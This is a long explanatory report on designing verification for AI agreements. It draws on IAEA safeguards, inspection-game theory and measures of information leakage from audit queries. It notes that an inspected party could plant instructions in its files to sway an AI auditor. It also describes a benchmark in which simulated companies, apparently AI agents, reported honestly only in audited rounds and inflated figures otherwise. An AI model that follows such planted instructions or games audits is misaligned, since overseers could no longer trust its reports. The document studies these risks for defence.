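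The chance of detection is easier to calculate. For a surprise visit, it depends on how long the evidence lasts. If misuse of the plant leaves visible signs for 30 days, and inspectors choose days at random through the year, there is about a 29 percent chance that at least one of four visits will happen while the signs are visible. With twelve visits, the chance is about 64 percent. If the signs last for 180 days, four visits give a 93 percent chance.

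The IAEA has found a way to collect longer-lasting evidence without making more visits. Since 1995, Miller writes, inspectors have wiped surfaces in the halls and analysed the particles, which operators can hardly avoid releasing. Miller credits this technique with dramatically improving the agency's ability to detect illicit production of highly enriched uranium. For an AI verifier, the closest equivalent is probably retaining hashes and records, since one query can then test work from any point in the period.

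The designers also limited what inspectors' instruments could reveal. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports that the project chose a "go/no-go" measurement for use in the halls. One version, described in *Application of the limited frequency-unannounced access strategy measurement technology*, tests whether the gas in a pipe exceeds 20 percent enrichment and whether such gas has passed through it before. The result is close to a verdict from a fixed list and does not reveal how the centrifuge works. The visit leaks more than the measurement does because the inspector also looks around the hall, a problem that a sealed auditor avoids.

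Surprise visits have become less reliable as plants have grown. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser consider a commercial plant with eight units. If its operator reconfigured one unit and fed it ten days of earlier output plus current production from the others, the plant could make 17 significant quantities a month, or one in less than two days. A later simulation by Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, also found that timely detection of misuse at modern plants is a challenge. The earlier paper proposes equipment that monitors the plant continuously and prompts inspectors to follow up quickly. The AI equivalent would be to screen every job inside the sealed environment and save queries for the suspicious ones.

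### Whether the goals are strict enough

Cochran, who wrote about the goals for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, considers the significant quantities about eight times too high for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. By the group's estimates, a state with low technical skill could build a 20-kiloton bomb with 6 kg of plutonium, and a highly skilled one could get a 1-kiloton explosion from 1 kg. Lowering the significant quantity for plutonium from 8 kg to 1 kg would require many more measurements. Suppose a store holds 500 cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium. If a thief empties eight cans, inspectors who measure 126 have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If the thief empties only one, they must measure 450 for the same chance.

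Cochran also objects that the IAEA's detection targets are too slow. The target for detecting an abrupt diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium was two to three weeks in 1983 and one month by 2005. Yet the agency itself estimated that turning these materials, in metal form, into weapon parts would take seven to ten days. Cochran finds that estimate reasonable, since Los Alamos must have made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even prompt detection would leave too little time for the IAEA to report to the United Nations Security Council and for diplomacy to work.

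Measurement error is also a problem at plants that handle loose material. A pilot plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium. Cochran puts the unexplained difference in such a plant's books at 0.5 to 1 percent, or 4 to 8 kg a year, which is up to one significant quantity. At a plant ten times larger, a state could hide the removal of that amount within the measurement error in about a month.

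The IAEA had already addressed much of this in a 1983 booklet. It described the goals as guidelines from which it derives a realistic target for each plant. At a few plants with low-enriched uranium, the target was as high as five significant quantities. A smaller diversion might still be detected, though with a lower probability, and the state would have to process the uranium further, which creates more chances of discovery. The IAEA considered slow diversion more likely than sudden diversion, and a very short detection time matters less when it takes a long time to collect enough material. It also argued that a regime able to rule out every small theft across many plants would be politically unacceptable.

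This is a fair defence of accepting less than certainty, but it does not answer the point about measurement error. More inspections can reduce random error, but according to the IAEA's glossary, repeating a measurement does not reduce systematic error. If the systematic error is larger than the amount of material a bomb requires, a bigger budget will not make the measurements accurate enough to detect the loss of that amount. The same problem applies to the auditor with a blind spot.

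### From uniform criteria to a plan for each state

The most damaging failure occurred in Iraq, where inspectors sampled only what the country declared, so sample sizes had little to do with it. Iraq was under IAEA safeguards and, according to the 1983 booklet, was meeting its obligations. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators learned of an extensive secret weapons programme, some of it close to the sites that inspectors had been visiting. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) treats the discovery as evidence of the system's limits.

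At the time, the IAEA was writing detailed Safeguards Criteria, which it completed in 1995. These specified what inspectors should do at each type of facility in every state, and how often. They were based on the assumption that any state might have a hidden plant for turning diverted material into a weapon. In 1993 the agency also began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to provide more information and wider access.

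The wider access let the IAEA relax some routine checks. If the agency finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity in a state with the protocol, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999. Inspections at certain facilities there can then fall below the level in the Criteria. From the early 2000s the agency developed a separate approach for each state, and since 2014 it has based these approaches on an analysis of the routes the state could technically use to acquire weapons material. Each step on a route can have its own target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a set time.

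Plans tailored to each state put effort where it matters most, but they invite complaints of unequal treatment, and the 1983 booklet lists non-discrimination among the constraints on the agency. In response, the IAEA tailors its plans using only six factors that it regards as objective, including the state's nuclear industry, the quality of its accounting and its cooperation with inspectors. The analysis of routes excludes any judgement about the state's intentions. To ask one developer fewer questions than another, an AI verifier would need a similar list, agreed before anyone knew which developers it would favour.

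### What an AI agreement could borrow

Negotiators could copy the procedure almost directly. Suppose they require the verifier to be able to detect an undeclared training project of one million chip-hours, and the average job record covers 10,000 chip-hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 100 bad records, as in the running example. A stated detection probability then fixes the number of checks, and both sides can see which assumption to dispute. The IAEA's experience also suggests that they should publish the detection probability an inspection achieves, since it can fall well below the planned level.

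The significant quantity has no direct equivalent in AI. The figure of eight kilograms of plutonium is disputed, but physics limits how far anyone can lower it. AI has no agreed amount of computing at which a model becomes dangerous, and the amount needed for any given ability falls as training methods improve. Accounting also works differently, because removing plutonium from a store reduces the stock, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights without changing any inventory. Chip time is a better candidate for accounting, because an hour of a chip's time used for a secret job cannot also be used for a declared one.

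Any threshold in chip-hours would therefore need regular revision, and so would the query budget. If better methods halved the computing a dangerous project required, the violation in the running example would shrink from 100 records to 50. The verifier would then need 582 checks instead of 296 for a 95 percent chance of detection, even if the developer's archive had not changed.

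## When the inspected party can count the inspections left

The sampling formulas assume that the developer decides how to cheat before the checks begin and learns nothing from them. If the verifier spreads its checks over months, the developer can watch them happen and wait. Suppose an agreement lasts ten quarters and allows three inspections, each a batch of queries large enough to expose any violation under way in that quarter. The verifier picks three of the ten quarters at random. A developer that chose its quarter in advance would get caught 30 percent of the time. If it instead counts the inspections, it can comply until the third is over and then cheat without being caught. It loses this chance only if the third inspection falls in the final quarter, so the plan works 70 percent of the time.

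### Dresher's inspection game

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation memorandum, modelled an inspector with a fixed number of checks. The inspector might check assembly-line items under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The game has n periods, m inspections and at most one violation. According to Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game*, the violator knows the number of inspections and learns of each one as it happens. An inspection catches a violation only if both occur in the same period.

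Let an undetected violation be worth 1 to the developer and cost the verifier 1. A detected violation costs the developer b and is worth b to the verifier. Compliance throughout gives both sides zero. Dresher set b at 1. If v(n, m) is what the verifier can expect with n periods and m inspections left, the verifier's payoffs in the current period are:

| | Developer complies now | Developer violates now |
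|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | v(n − 1, m − 1) | +b |
| Verifier does not inspect | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

With ten quarters, three inspections and b = 1, the entries in the left column are −0.61 and −0.43. An inspection that finds nothing makes the verifier worse off, because it has one fewer inspection left.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. The developer would wait if it knew the verifier would inspect this quarter, and cheat if it knew the verifier would not. The verifier would inspect if it knew the developer would cheat now, and save the inspection if it knew the developer would comply. Each side therefore has to randomise, with odds that make the other side's two options equally good. The verifier inspects in the first quarter with probability 0.26, and the developer cheats in that quarter with probability 0.08.

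A general solution comes from von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*. For one violation it is:

v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m)

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The verifier should inspect the current period with probability s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m). In the example, s(10, 3) is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 and C(9, 3) is 84, so the value is −84/176, or about −0.48. Since s(9, 2) is 46, the chance of inspection in the first quarter is 46/176.

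The next table gives the results for ten quarters and b = 1. The last column shows what the verifier could expect if the developer had to choose its quarter without seeing any inspections.

| Inspections | Value to the verifier | Gain from the last one added | Chance of inspecting the first quarter | Value if the developer cannot see inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | – | 0 | −1.00 |
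| 1 | −0.82 | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.80 |
| 2 | −0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.60 |
| 3 | −0.48 | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.40 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.34 | −0.20 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0 |

The best plan for three inspections favours later quarters. It inspects the final quarter 52 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent when all sets of three quarters are equally likely. As a result, a developer that waits for the third inspection and then cheats succeeds 48 percent of the time instead of 70.

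If the parties can agree on how much harm leakage does, they can use the third column to decide where to stop. Suppose they agree that the answers from one inspection do 0.14 times as much harm as an undetected violation. The budget is then four, because the fourth inspection adds 0.15 and the fifth adds only 0.13. If the harm were 0.10, the budget would be five, since a sixth inspection adds slightly less than that. If it were 0.20, even the first inspection would do more harm than good. The first few inspections add such similar amounts that a modest disagreement over the harm from leakage can change the budget from five inspections to none.

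### Announcing the odds in advance

In Dresher's model, the inspector wins when it detects a violation. In practice, detection usually means that the agreement has failed, and both sides would have preferred compliance. Maschler's *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (1966) drops the assumption that one side's loss is the other's gain and lets the inspector announce its random plan beforehand, which game theorists call inspector leadership. The inspected party has already promised to comply, so it cannot openly threaten a violation in response.

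The verifier announces the odds of an inspection but not the dates. In von Stengel's version, a roulette wheel or another device with verifiable odds determines in each period whether an inspection takes place. The odds are essentially those from the original game, which leave the developer indifferent between cheating and complying. If the verifier raises them slightly, complying becomes the better choice for as long as inspections remain.

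Commitment can help the verifier a lot. Suppose the verifier loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one. With ten quarters and three inspections, it expects to lose 0.84 if it cannot commit and 0.48 if it does. The developer's expected gain is 0.48 either way, but it cheats much less often when the verifier commits. Without commitment, the developer gets away with a violation about 72 percent of the time and gets caught about 24 percent of the time. With commitment, those figures fall to 48 percent and zero.

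This depends on the verifier keeping its word. Once the verifier expects the developer to comply, it would rather save the inspection for later, and if the developer suspects this, it again has a reason to cheat. A public source of random numbers, like the one Karamuk and colleagues use to draw samples, would let both sides confirm that each inspection took place when the draw required it.

Leadership no longer helps the verifier once the budget is gone. If the verifier has used its third and last inspection and quarters remain, the developer can cheat without risk of detection, and in von Stengel's solution it does. The 0.48 in the example is the chance that the budget runs out before the final quarter.

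Heavier penalties make early exhaustion less likely, because the verifier can use fewer inspections in the early quarters and still deter cheating. If the penalty for detection were nine times what the developer hoped to gain, three inspections would leave it a 4 percent chance of a safe quarter, but one inspection would still leave a 47 percent chance. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, examine the smallest case, with two periods, one inspection and no leadership, and find that the inspected party cheats with positive probability however severe the penalty.

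### Budgets without a safe ending

An inspection in Dresher's game can't be divided, but queries can be spread across quarters. In the running example, three inspections of 295 queries each would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a violation in their own quarters and no chance in any other. Spreading the same 885 queries over ten quarters allows 88 queries a quarter and a 59 percent chance of detection in each. With b = 1, a developer that gets caught ends up two units worse off than one that succeeds, so any chance above 50 percent deters it. Even 70 queries a quarter would be enough to deter a violation in every quarter.

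Splitting the query budget evenly across quarters works because the first queries in a batch add the most to the chance of detection. The verifier should not be able to borrow queries from later quarters, and it should draw each sample only after the quarter has closed, when the developer can no longer react to it. The developer can still count the checks left when they are hard to divide, as with site visits or the deeper disclosures that follow an alarm.

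Overlapping periods help deter cheating after a budget runs out. Dresher's inspector cannot find a violation after its period has passed, but a verifier that holds hashes of old records can. If each quarter's budget also covers records from earlier quarters, cheating after the last inspection is safe only until the next budget begins. The parties could also split the budget in two and renew the halves at different times, so that the developer would rarely see both at zero. The end of the agreement remains a weak point unless some checks continue after it expires. Late detection may also be of little use if the developer has already finished a secret model.

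Another option, which von Stengel mentions as a possible extension, is to fix the frequency of inspections instead of their number. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a "memoryless" schedule for a team of five inspectors, in which the chance of an inspection at any moment does not depend on how many have already happened. Renewing the budget at random times would have a similar effect, since the developer could not tell how long it would be safe from inspection.

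Suppose each of the ten quarters has a 30 percent chance of inspection, whatever came before. The average is still three inspections, and the developer's expected gain falls from 0.48 to 0.40 because counting no longer helps it. But there is a 35 percent chance of more than three inspections and a 5 percent chance of more than five, so this plan cannot guarantee a leakage cap. A ceiling of six inspections would restore the guarantee and weaken deterrence only slightly, raising the developer's expected gain to 0.42. However, a developer that can tolerate the leakage from six inspections could allow all six, and its expected gain would then be only 0.10. A fixed chance of inspection each quarter therefore makes sense mainly if the inspected party cares more about average leakage than about the worst case.

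Hiding the remaining count is more attractive. With b = 1, four unseen inspections protect the verifier about as well as five that the developer can count. The difference is much larger when penalties are heavy. If the penalty for detection is nine times the gain, a single unseen inspection in ten quarters reduces the developer's expected gain to zero, while a visible one leaves it at 0.47.

Burnat and Davidson (2026) give some evidence that keeping the inspection schedule secret matters in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. They simulated a company that reports a figure in twelve rounds, four of which an auditor checks. When the company knew which rounds would be checked, it reported honestly in those and inflated the figure in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it. When the schedule was secret, the auditor caught the company in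 all 30 runs, even if the company tried to guess which rounds would be checked and reported honestly in those. But these simulated companies cheated in most rounds, and one that cheated in a single round would have escaped two times in three.

People respond to predictable inspections in much the same way. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment on sales of hake, a fish vendors were not supposed to sell. Vendors hid the fish about 3.5 times as often when inspections were frequent and predictable as under any other regime, since frequent visits had helped them learn the schedule.

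An AI developer can easily count inspections in Cankaya's design, because it delivers the chosen records itself. To hide the count, the verifier could request records every quarter and let a random draw inside the sealed environment decide whether to check them. The environment would have to release a message of the same form and length either way, and reveal the total number of checks only when the term ended. The developer would therefore rely on a counter it could not read to enforce its leakage cap, and it may accept this only if it has examined the software thoroughly.

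Always reserving the third inspection for the tenth quarter backfires, because the developer then treats the ninth quarter as the last. The game shrinks to nine quarters and two inspections, and the verifier's expected loss rises from 0.48 to 0.61. To work, a reserve has to keep the developer at risk in every quarter after the regular inspections run out. With b = 1, that takes more than a 50 percent chance of an extra inspection in each remaining quarter. If the penalty for detection is nine times the gain, anything above 10 percent is enough.

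The IAEA's special inspections, which fall outside the routine maximum, serve partly as such a reserve. For outside reviews of AI developers, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers regular reviews, event-triggered reviews and unannounced random spot checks, and notes that these can be combined. Spot checks would do the most to keep violations risky in late quarters, if they don't draw on the same visible budget.

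### Repeated cheating, errors and delay

Von Stengel's main result concerns a developer that plans several violations. The verifier's best odds of inspection do not depend on how many it plans or whether earlier ones succeeded, which is useful because a verifier cannot know about violations it missed. The result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, but the rewards can differ, as they would for a series of thefts in which the last one completes a bomb. The verifier's losses still grow with the number of violations planned. With ten quarters, three inspections and b = 1, a developer that cheats as often as it can expects to gain 1.19, compared with 0.48 from a single violation.

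In these models the game ends when the verifier catches a violation. Ferguson and Melolidakis also study a version that continues after detection, in which a company has truckloads of toxic waste to dispose of. Each load costs the company 1 if an inspector catches it dumping and q if it disposes of the load legally. If the company can dump a load every day, the inspector should inspect with probability q each day, regardless of how many days or inspections remain. With twenty days, one inspection and q = 1/2, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/2. Saving inspections for later is therefore right only under certain assumptions. Ferguson and Melolidakis consider the version that ends on detection better suited to arms control. An AI agreement would probably also end on detection, since the parties would be unlikely to continue as before after a proven violation.

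Missed violations are easy to add to the game. If the auditor overlooks one violation in five, the verifier's expected loss with three inspections rises from 0.48 to 0.56. False alarms are harder to add because they hurt both sides, so one side's loss is no longer the other's gain. When both sides adapt during the game, Avenhaus and Krieger can solve the case with false alarms only for a single inspection.

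False alarms are easier to manage when the inspector leads, meaning that it announces its test procedure before the other party decides whether to comply. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) analyze this case in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*. If the timing of detection does not affect the payoffs, a procedure can be judged by its overall chances of raising a false alarm and of missing a violation. The inspector then has no reason to raise an alarm before the end, since waiting brings more data. If earlier detection is worth more, the relevant numbers are the average times until an alarm for a party that complies and for one that cheats. False alarms also weaken deterrence in this model, because a developer that expects accusations even when it complies has less to lose by cheating.

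Dresher's game treats time crudely, because detecting a violation counts only in the period when it occurs. Avenhaus and Krieger call this approach "critical time" and link it to the IAEA's conversion times. Their alternative, "playing for time", measures the delay between the start of a violation and its discovery. For an AI agreement, the natural critical time is the time a developer needs to go from starting a secret training run to having a usable model. The periods would then shorten as training gets faster, and a fixed number of inspections would have to cover more of them.

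None of these models accounts for the harm from leakage. They show how best to use inspections that are scarce because inspectors are few or a treaty limits their number. The closest is a one-period game in *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), where each inspection costs the inspector a fixed amount c. If l is the profit from an undetected violation, f the fine and λ the chance that an inspection detects a violation, the equilibrium chance of a violation is c / (λ(l + f)). The equilibrium chance of an inspection is l / (λ(l + f)), which does not depend on c, so costlier inspections lead to more violations but not to fewer inspections.

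Leakage cannot simply replace c, because the inspected party bears it and the verifier may even benefit from it. A verifier that wanted the secrets would use its whole budget even if it were certain that the developer complied. Each inspection would also harm the developer whether or not it cheated, so the best budget for deterrence could be one that no honest developer would agree to. The figure of 0.14 per inspection in the ten-quarter example therefore has to be set outside the game, by estimating what the answers reveal.

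## How leakage grows with the number of queries

The simplest way to estimate how much the answers reveal is to count the different sequences of answers the verifier could receive. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses this count to defend a budget of about 40 questions per session. The paper's system is meant for an outsider who wants to check a claim about private files the owner refuses to hand over, such as whether a company's code does what a paper describes.

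### The Agentic Witnessing protocol

The inspected party first signs a ticket that limits the number of questions and how often the auditor may consult the files for each question (50 times in Rowstron's example). The inspected party then hashes every file so that it cannot alter one during the session. The auditor is a language model agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose hardware can attest to which program is running there. The agent can only list, search and read the files.

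The verifier also uses a language model, which breaks a broad question into smaller true-or-false questions, choosing each one based on the answers so far. The auditor returns "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a fixed filter blocks any other output. The verifier receives a signed certificate for each verdict but no explanation. The auditor's reasoning goes into a log that only the inspected party can decrypt.

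That log is a weak point. Rowstron accepts that an inspected party could plant instructions in its files to get the auditor to approve them, and relies on the signed log to preserve evidence of this. A court could order a company to decrypt its log but could not reliably make a rival government do so.

### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron tried a prototype on 21 computer science papers with public code, treating the code as private. The prototype only emulated the protected hardware. The auditor also sent what it read to a remote model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the model's provider could see material outside any query budget. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise, and it would rule out using the setup between rival states.

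Each audit consisted of five broad questions. The first two were whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from it. The answer was "yes" in 37 of 42 cases, and Rowstron's inspection suggested that the auditor was right not to answer "yes" in the other five. One repository lacked changes to the operating system that its paper depended on, and another was little more than a skeleton. As a negative control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase, and all 42 answers were "no". The auditor also examined Rowstron's project at an early stage and noticed that the draft paper described a query limit that the code did not yet enforce.

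The other three questions were whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. These answers should not depend on the paper, but 18 of the 63 changed when Rowstron substituted the wrong paper. A coding tool with full access to the files agreed with every answer to the first two questions but disagreed with 11 of the 63 answers to the other three. The tool also ran on a Gemini model, so it may make the same mistakes as the auditor, which makes its agreement weaker evidence.

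The audits with the correct papers took between 23 and 54 questions, with an average of 38. Seven took more than 40, so a strict cap of 40 would have cut a third of these audits short.

### What a thief could do with 80 bits

Let K be the number of questions and A the number of possible verdicts. Rowstron's bound is:

leakage ≤ K × log2(A)

If each of 40 questions can receive one of four verdicts, the verifier can see 4^40 = 2^80 different sequences of verdicts, so the answers can leak at most 80 bits. This bound holds however the verifier words its questions.

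Rowstron concludes, correctly for a single session, that a verifier could not reconstruct a model's weights or a 256-bit encryption key, but many secrets are smaller. A hostile verifier can ask whether the first bit of a secret is 1, then the second, and so on. If a developer used one of 16 possible training methods, four yes-or-no questions would identify it. Two questions would be enough if each assigned a different meaning to each of the auditor's four verdicts and the auditor complied. Even a 128-bit key might be recoverable, since learning 80 of its bits would leave about 280 trillion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try.

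A cap per session also does little to limit total leakage if sessions repeat. A thief could extract the 256-bit key in four sessions at two bits a question, or in seven at one bit. Rowstron's auditor keeps no memory between sessions, so an attack in one cannot influence the next, but the auditor also cannot count earlier questions. The inspected party can keep count because it issues the tickets, but it needs an agreed limit for the whole period to justify refusing another session.

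### Fixed checks and adaptive questions

The bound is far too pessimistic for the random checks in the running example. There the verifier asks the same question about every record it draws, and a compliant developer almost always gets the same verdict. If a fraction f of good records trigger a false alarm, each check carries on average:

f × log2(1/f) + (1 − f) × log2(1/(1 − f)) bits

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, each check carries about 0.011 bits. The 228 checks needed for 90 percent detection therefore carry about 2.6 bits in total, compared with a ceiling of 456 bits.

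| False-alarm rate per check | Ceiling for 228 checks | Average information from a compliant developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 456 bits | 0.3 bits |
| 0.1% | 456 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 1% | 456 bits | 18 bits |

Forty free-form questions can carry 80 bits, and it would take about 7,000 fixed checks at the middle rate to carry as much. The number of queries is therefore a poor guide to leakage unless the agreement also specifies who chooses the wording. Even the 2.6 bits may contain no secrets, since a flag reveals nothing about the record if false alarms occur at random. But if false alarms are more common for unusual jobs, a flag leaks information by marking a job as unusual.

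Free-form questions are dangerous partly because the verifier can adapt them to earlier answers. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, illustrate this with a row of numbered envelopes. One contains a secret, and each of the others contains a slip giving the number of the secret's envelope. A thief who reads the first slip before choosing again needs to open at most two envelopes, while one who must commit to a list in advance may have to open all but one.

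However, Boreale and Pampaloni also prove that adapting has limited value when there are few questions to choose from. If an adaptive thief asks l questions, chosen from h available, a fixed list of h × l questions reveals at least as much. If the answers contain no randomness, the fixed list needs only h questions, because repeating a question adds nothing. In their example, a thief has ten anonymous hospital records, wants to find one patient's, and can ask a source for the patient's postcode, age or discharge date. One adaptive plan with two questions yields 2.45 bits on average, while asking all three in a fixed order yields 2.92. Identifying the record for certain would take 3.32 bits, but two pairs of records match on all three details, so the thief cannot tell the records in each pair apart, even by asking more questions.

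A fixed menu can therefore cap leakage even without a limit on queries. If every question on it has the same answer for two training methods, the verifier can never learn which one the developer used. With free-form questions, h is effectively unlimited and the theorem gives no useful protection. Computing the worst case is also impractical when the set of possible questions is very large. Boreale and Pampaloni show that even deciding whether any single question leaks anything is then NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites earlier simulations in which adaptive attackers extracted much more than non-adaptive ones.

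The timing of a query can affect leakage even when the verifier asks only one question. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *The Privacy Cost of Writing an Audit Receipt*, consider an archive that publishes a short receipt for each event. In one example, the event is one of nine cells in a three-by-three grid, and the receipt reveals either its row or its column, with equal probability. A reader who must choose which coordinate to ask for before seeing the receipt identifies the cell two times in three, while one who sees the receipt first can ask for the missing coordinate and always identify the cell.

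They also calculate how many follow-up questions such an archive can allow. In one example, each event is an internet connection that used one of eight encryption settings, and the archive's owner wants to stop readers from identifying the setting more than 70 percent of the time. In the most favourable case, readers may ask a second question for up to 60 percent of events. When two of the recorded details are correlated, the limit falls to 40 percent, even though each detail is as common as before. The right budget therefore depends on patterns in the secret data, and the inspected party may be unable to justify its budget without revealing them.

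### What an inspector learns from a warhead

Arms control researchers have faced the same measurement problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but each measurement may reveal something about its design. In *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, Macdonald and Kemp (2018) object to the usual measure of leakage, the fall in the inspector's uncertainty, because it counts growing confidence as learning even when the inspector grows more confident of something false.

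They measure accuracy instead. If an inspector gave the true design a 1 in 16 chance before a measurement and a 1 in 4 chance afterwards, the inspector learned two bits. If the chance fell to 1 in 32, the inspector lost one. Averaged over all possible results, the amount learned has two parts:

learning = I(Θ; X) + D(p_true(X) ‖ p_0(X))

Θ is the secret property and X is the result of the measurement. The first term, "natural learning", is the information the result gives about the secret to someone who already knows how common each value of the secret is. The second, "corrective learning", is the distance between the results that occur and those the inspector expected. The owner can calculate natural learning, which is the least the inspector will learn on average. Corrective learning has no general upper limit, and it depends on what the inspector believed beforehand, which the owner has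 to guess.

The second term, corrective learning, can be much larger than the first. Suppose a developer uses a secret technique in 90 percent of its jobs, the verifier believes the figure is 10 percent, and a verdict reveals whether one random job used it. The natural learning is 0.47 bits and the corrective learning is 2.54 bits, so the verifier learns about three bits on average from a single yes-or-no answer. Rowstron's bound is only one bit for such an answer, but it is an average weighted by how likely the verifier thinks each answer is, and this verifier expected "no". A party whose rivals badly misjudge it therefore stands to reveal more with each answer than the bound suggests.

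A verifier who repeats a measurement usually learns less each time, because the earlier results make the next one easier to predict. For a typical noisy instrument, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Compared with a single reading, one more bit of precision takes about four readings, and two more bits take about sixteen. Leakage can be relied on to slow like this only when the verifier keeps measuring the same thing. A verifier trying to steal a random key can ask about a different bit each time and learn one full bit per query until it has the whole key.

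Macdonald and Kemp tested their measure by simulating 10,000 warheads, each with one secret number that an inspector estimated from up to 100 noisy readings. Across cases, the new measure correlated at 0.88 with the error in the inspector's estimate, compared with 0.45 for the usual measure. They then added a random offset to the readings and told the inspector only the distribution of such offsets. The inspector settled on estimates that were off by 9.5 on average, when the true values averaged 40. The usual measure still indicated steady learning, while the new one fell in almost all cases.

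In the first simulation, though, the two measures tracked the average error almost equally well and differed mainly in individual cases. The simpler measure may be good enough for setting a budget in advance, when only averages are available, if the verifier understands how the auditor works. Neither measure accounts for which secrets matter. Macdonald and Kemp suggest that the owner give each property a weight, but they expect the owner to keep the weights private because they would reveal what it most wants to hide.

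### Leaks outside the verdict

A verifier can also learn secret information when no answer arrives. In Cankaya's design, each side has its own computer inside the sealed environment, and a result leaves only if the two agree. A malicious computer supplied by the verifier could read a secret bit and deliberately disagree if the bit is 1. The check still blocks false results, but the verifier learns the bit from whether a result comes out. Cankaya takes this idea from Yen and Joye's *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (2000). That paper describes how an attacker can disturb a security chip and learn bits of its key from whether it still answers correctly, even if the chip checks its results before releasing them.

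Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on a budget for faults and to investigate whenever the verifier's equipment exceeds it. The draft counts one bit per deliberate fault, which may be too low, because the choice of which check to spoil also carries information. If the agreement tolerates up to three faults in 228 checks, the verifier's computer can produce almost two million different fault patterns, enough to carry about 21 bits. Even one tolerated fault allows almost eight bits, three times as much as the verdicts carry at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, so the fault budget could matter more than the query budget.

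The time an answer takes can leak information too. Rowstron's auditor took between 16 and 126 seconds to answer simple questions about its own codebase. Answers took longer when it had to consult the files more often. A verifier that could distinguish eight response times would gain up to three more bits per question, which is more than the verdict can carry. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this. At that pace the average audit of 38 questions would take almost 13 hours, whereas the slowest in the test took 85 minutes. In Cankaya's design, the inspected party's equipment forwards each result and can hold it back for a random time or send it in a batch. The verifier's equipment compares the result it sent with the one that came out of the inspected party's equipment, so the inspected party cannot alter it on the way.

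Questions can also reveal what the verifier suspects. The inspected party in Rowstron's protocol sees which files the auditor opens and later receives a log of every question. If the verifier asks about one training run in March, the developer may conclude that an informant or a spy agency told the verifier about it. Rowstron mentions that the inspected party could approve each question in advance, which would block attempts at theft but also warn a cheater before the auditor looked. Random checks do not reveal the verifier's suspicions because the choice of records does not depend on them.

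### Ledgers that charge for each answer

The parties could add up how much each answer may reveal, instead of counting questions, and stop the session when the total reaches the leakage cap. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for people who want a powerful cloud model's help with a private document. A small model on the user's device reads the document and adjusts the cloud model's answer word by word. Each adjustment adds to the total according to how far it moves the answer from what the cloud model would have written without the document, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

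Suppose the document contains a random six-digit code, which amounts to 13.8 nats. A budget of 4 nats limits the cloud's chance of guessing the code to 34 percent. This protection is weak because the budget limits average leakage, and a system that reveals the whole code about a third of the time leaks about 4 nats on average. Limiting the chance of a correct guess to 1 in 1,000 would require a budget of 0.006 nats.

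A hard cap on verdicts limits leakage much better. If each verdict is one of four options, five verdicts can form only 1,024 sequences. A thief's chance of guessing a code with a million possible values is then at most about 0.1 percent, even with ideal questions, but ten verdicts could reveal the whole code.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how a budget affects leakage and accuracy. When they planted codes in documents and asked for them, the system revealed 46 of 48 without a budget and none with a budget of 4 or 16 nats. On school mathematics problems whose numbers the cloud model could not see, the system with its smallest local model got 83 percent right without a budget, at an average charge of 72 nats per answer. With a budget of 16 nats, it got only 2 percent right. Charges add up across answers about the same document, so they recommend a separate ledger for each document. Their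 guarantee does not cover leakage through timing.

The ledger must also carry over from one session to the next. In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) studied AI tutors meant to give hints without revealing the answer. In their simulation, students asked for one step of a problem per session, for up to twelve sessions. When the limit on disclosure reset with each session, about a third of the students obtained the answer, however strict the limit was. At the strictest setting, a ledger that carried over reduced this to 13.6 percent, but a weak, honest student could finish only 86 percent of the problems, compared with 95 percent at the loosest setting. With two real language models and shorter problems, the ledger was no better than the limit that reset.

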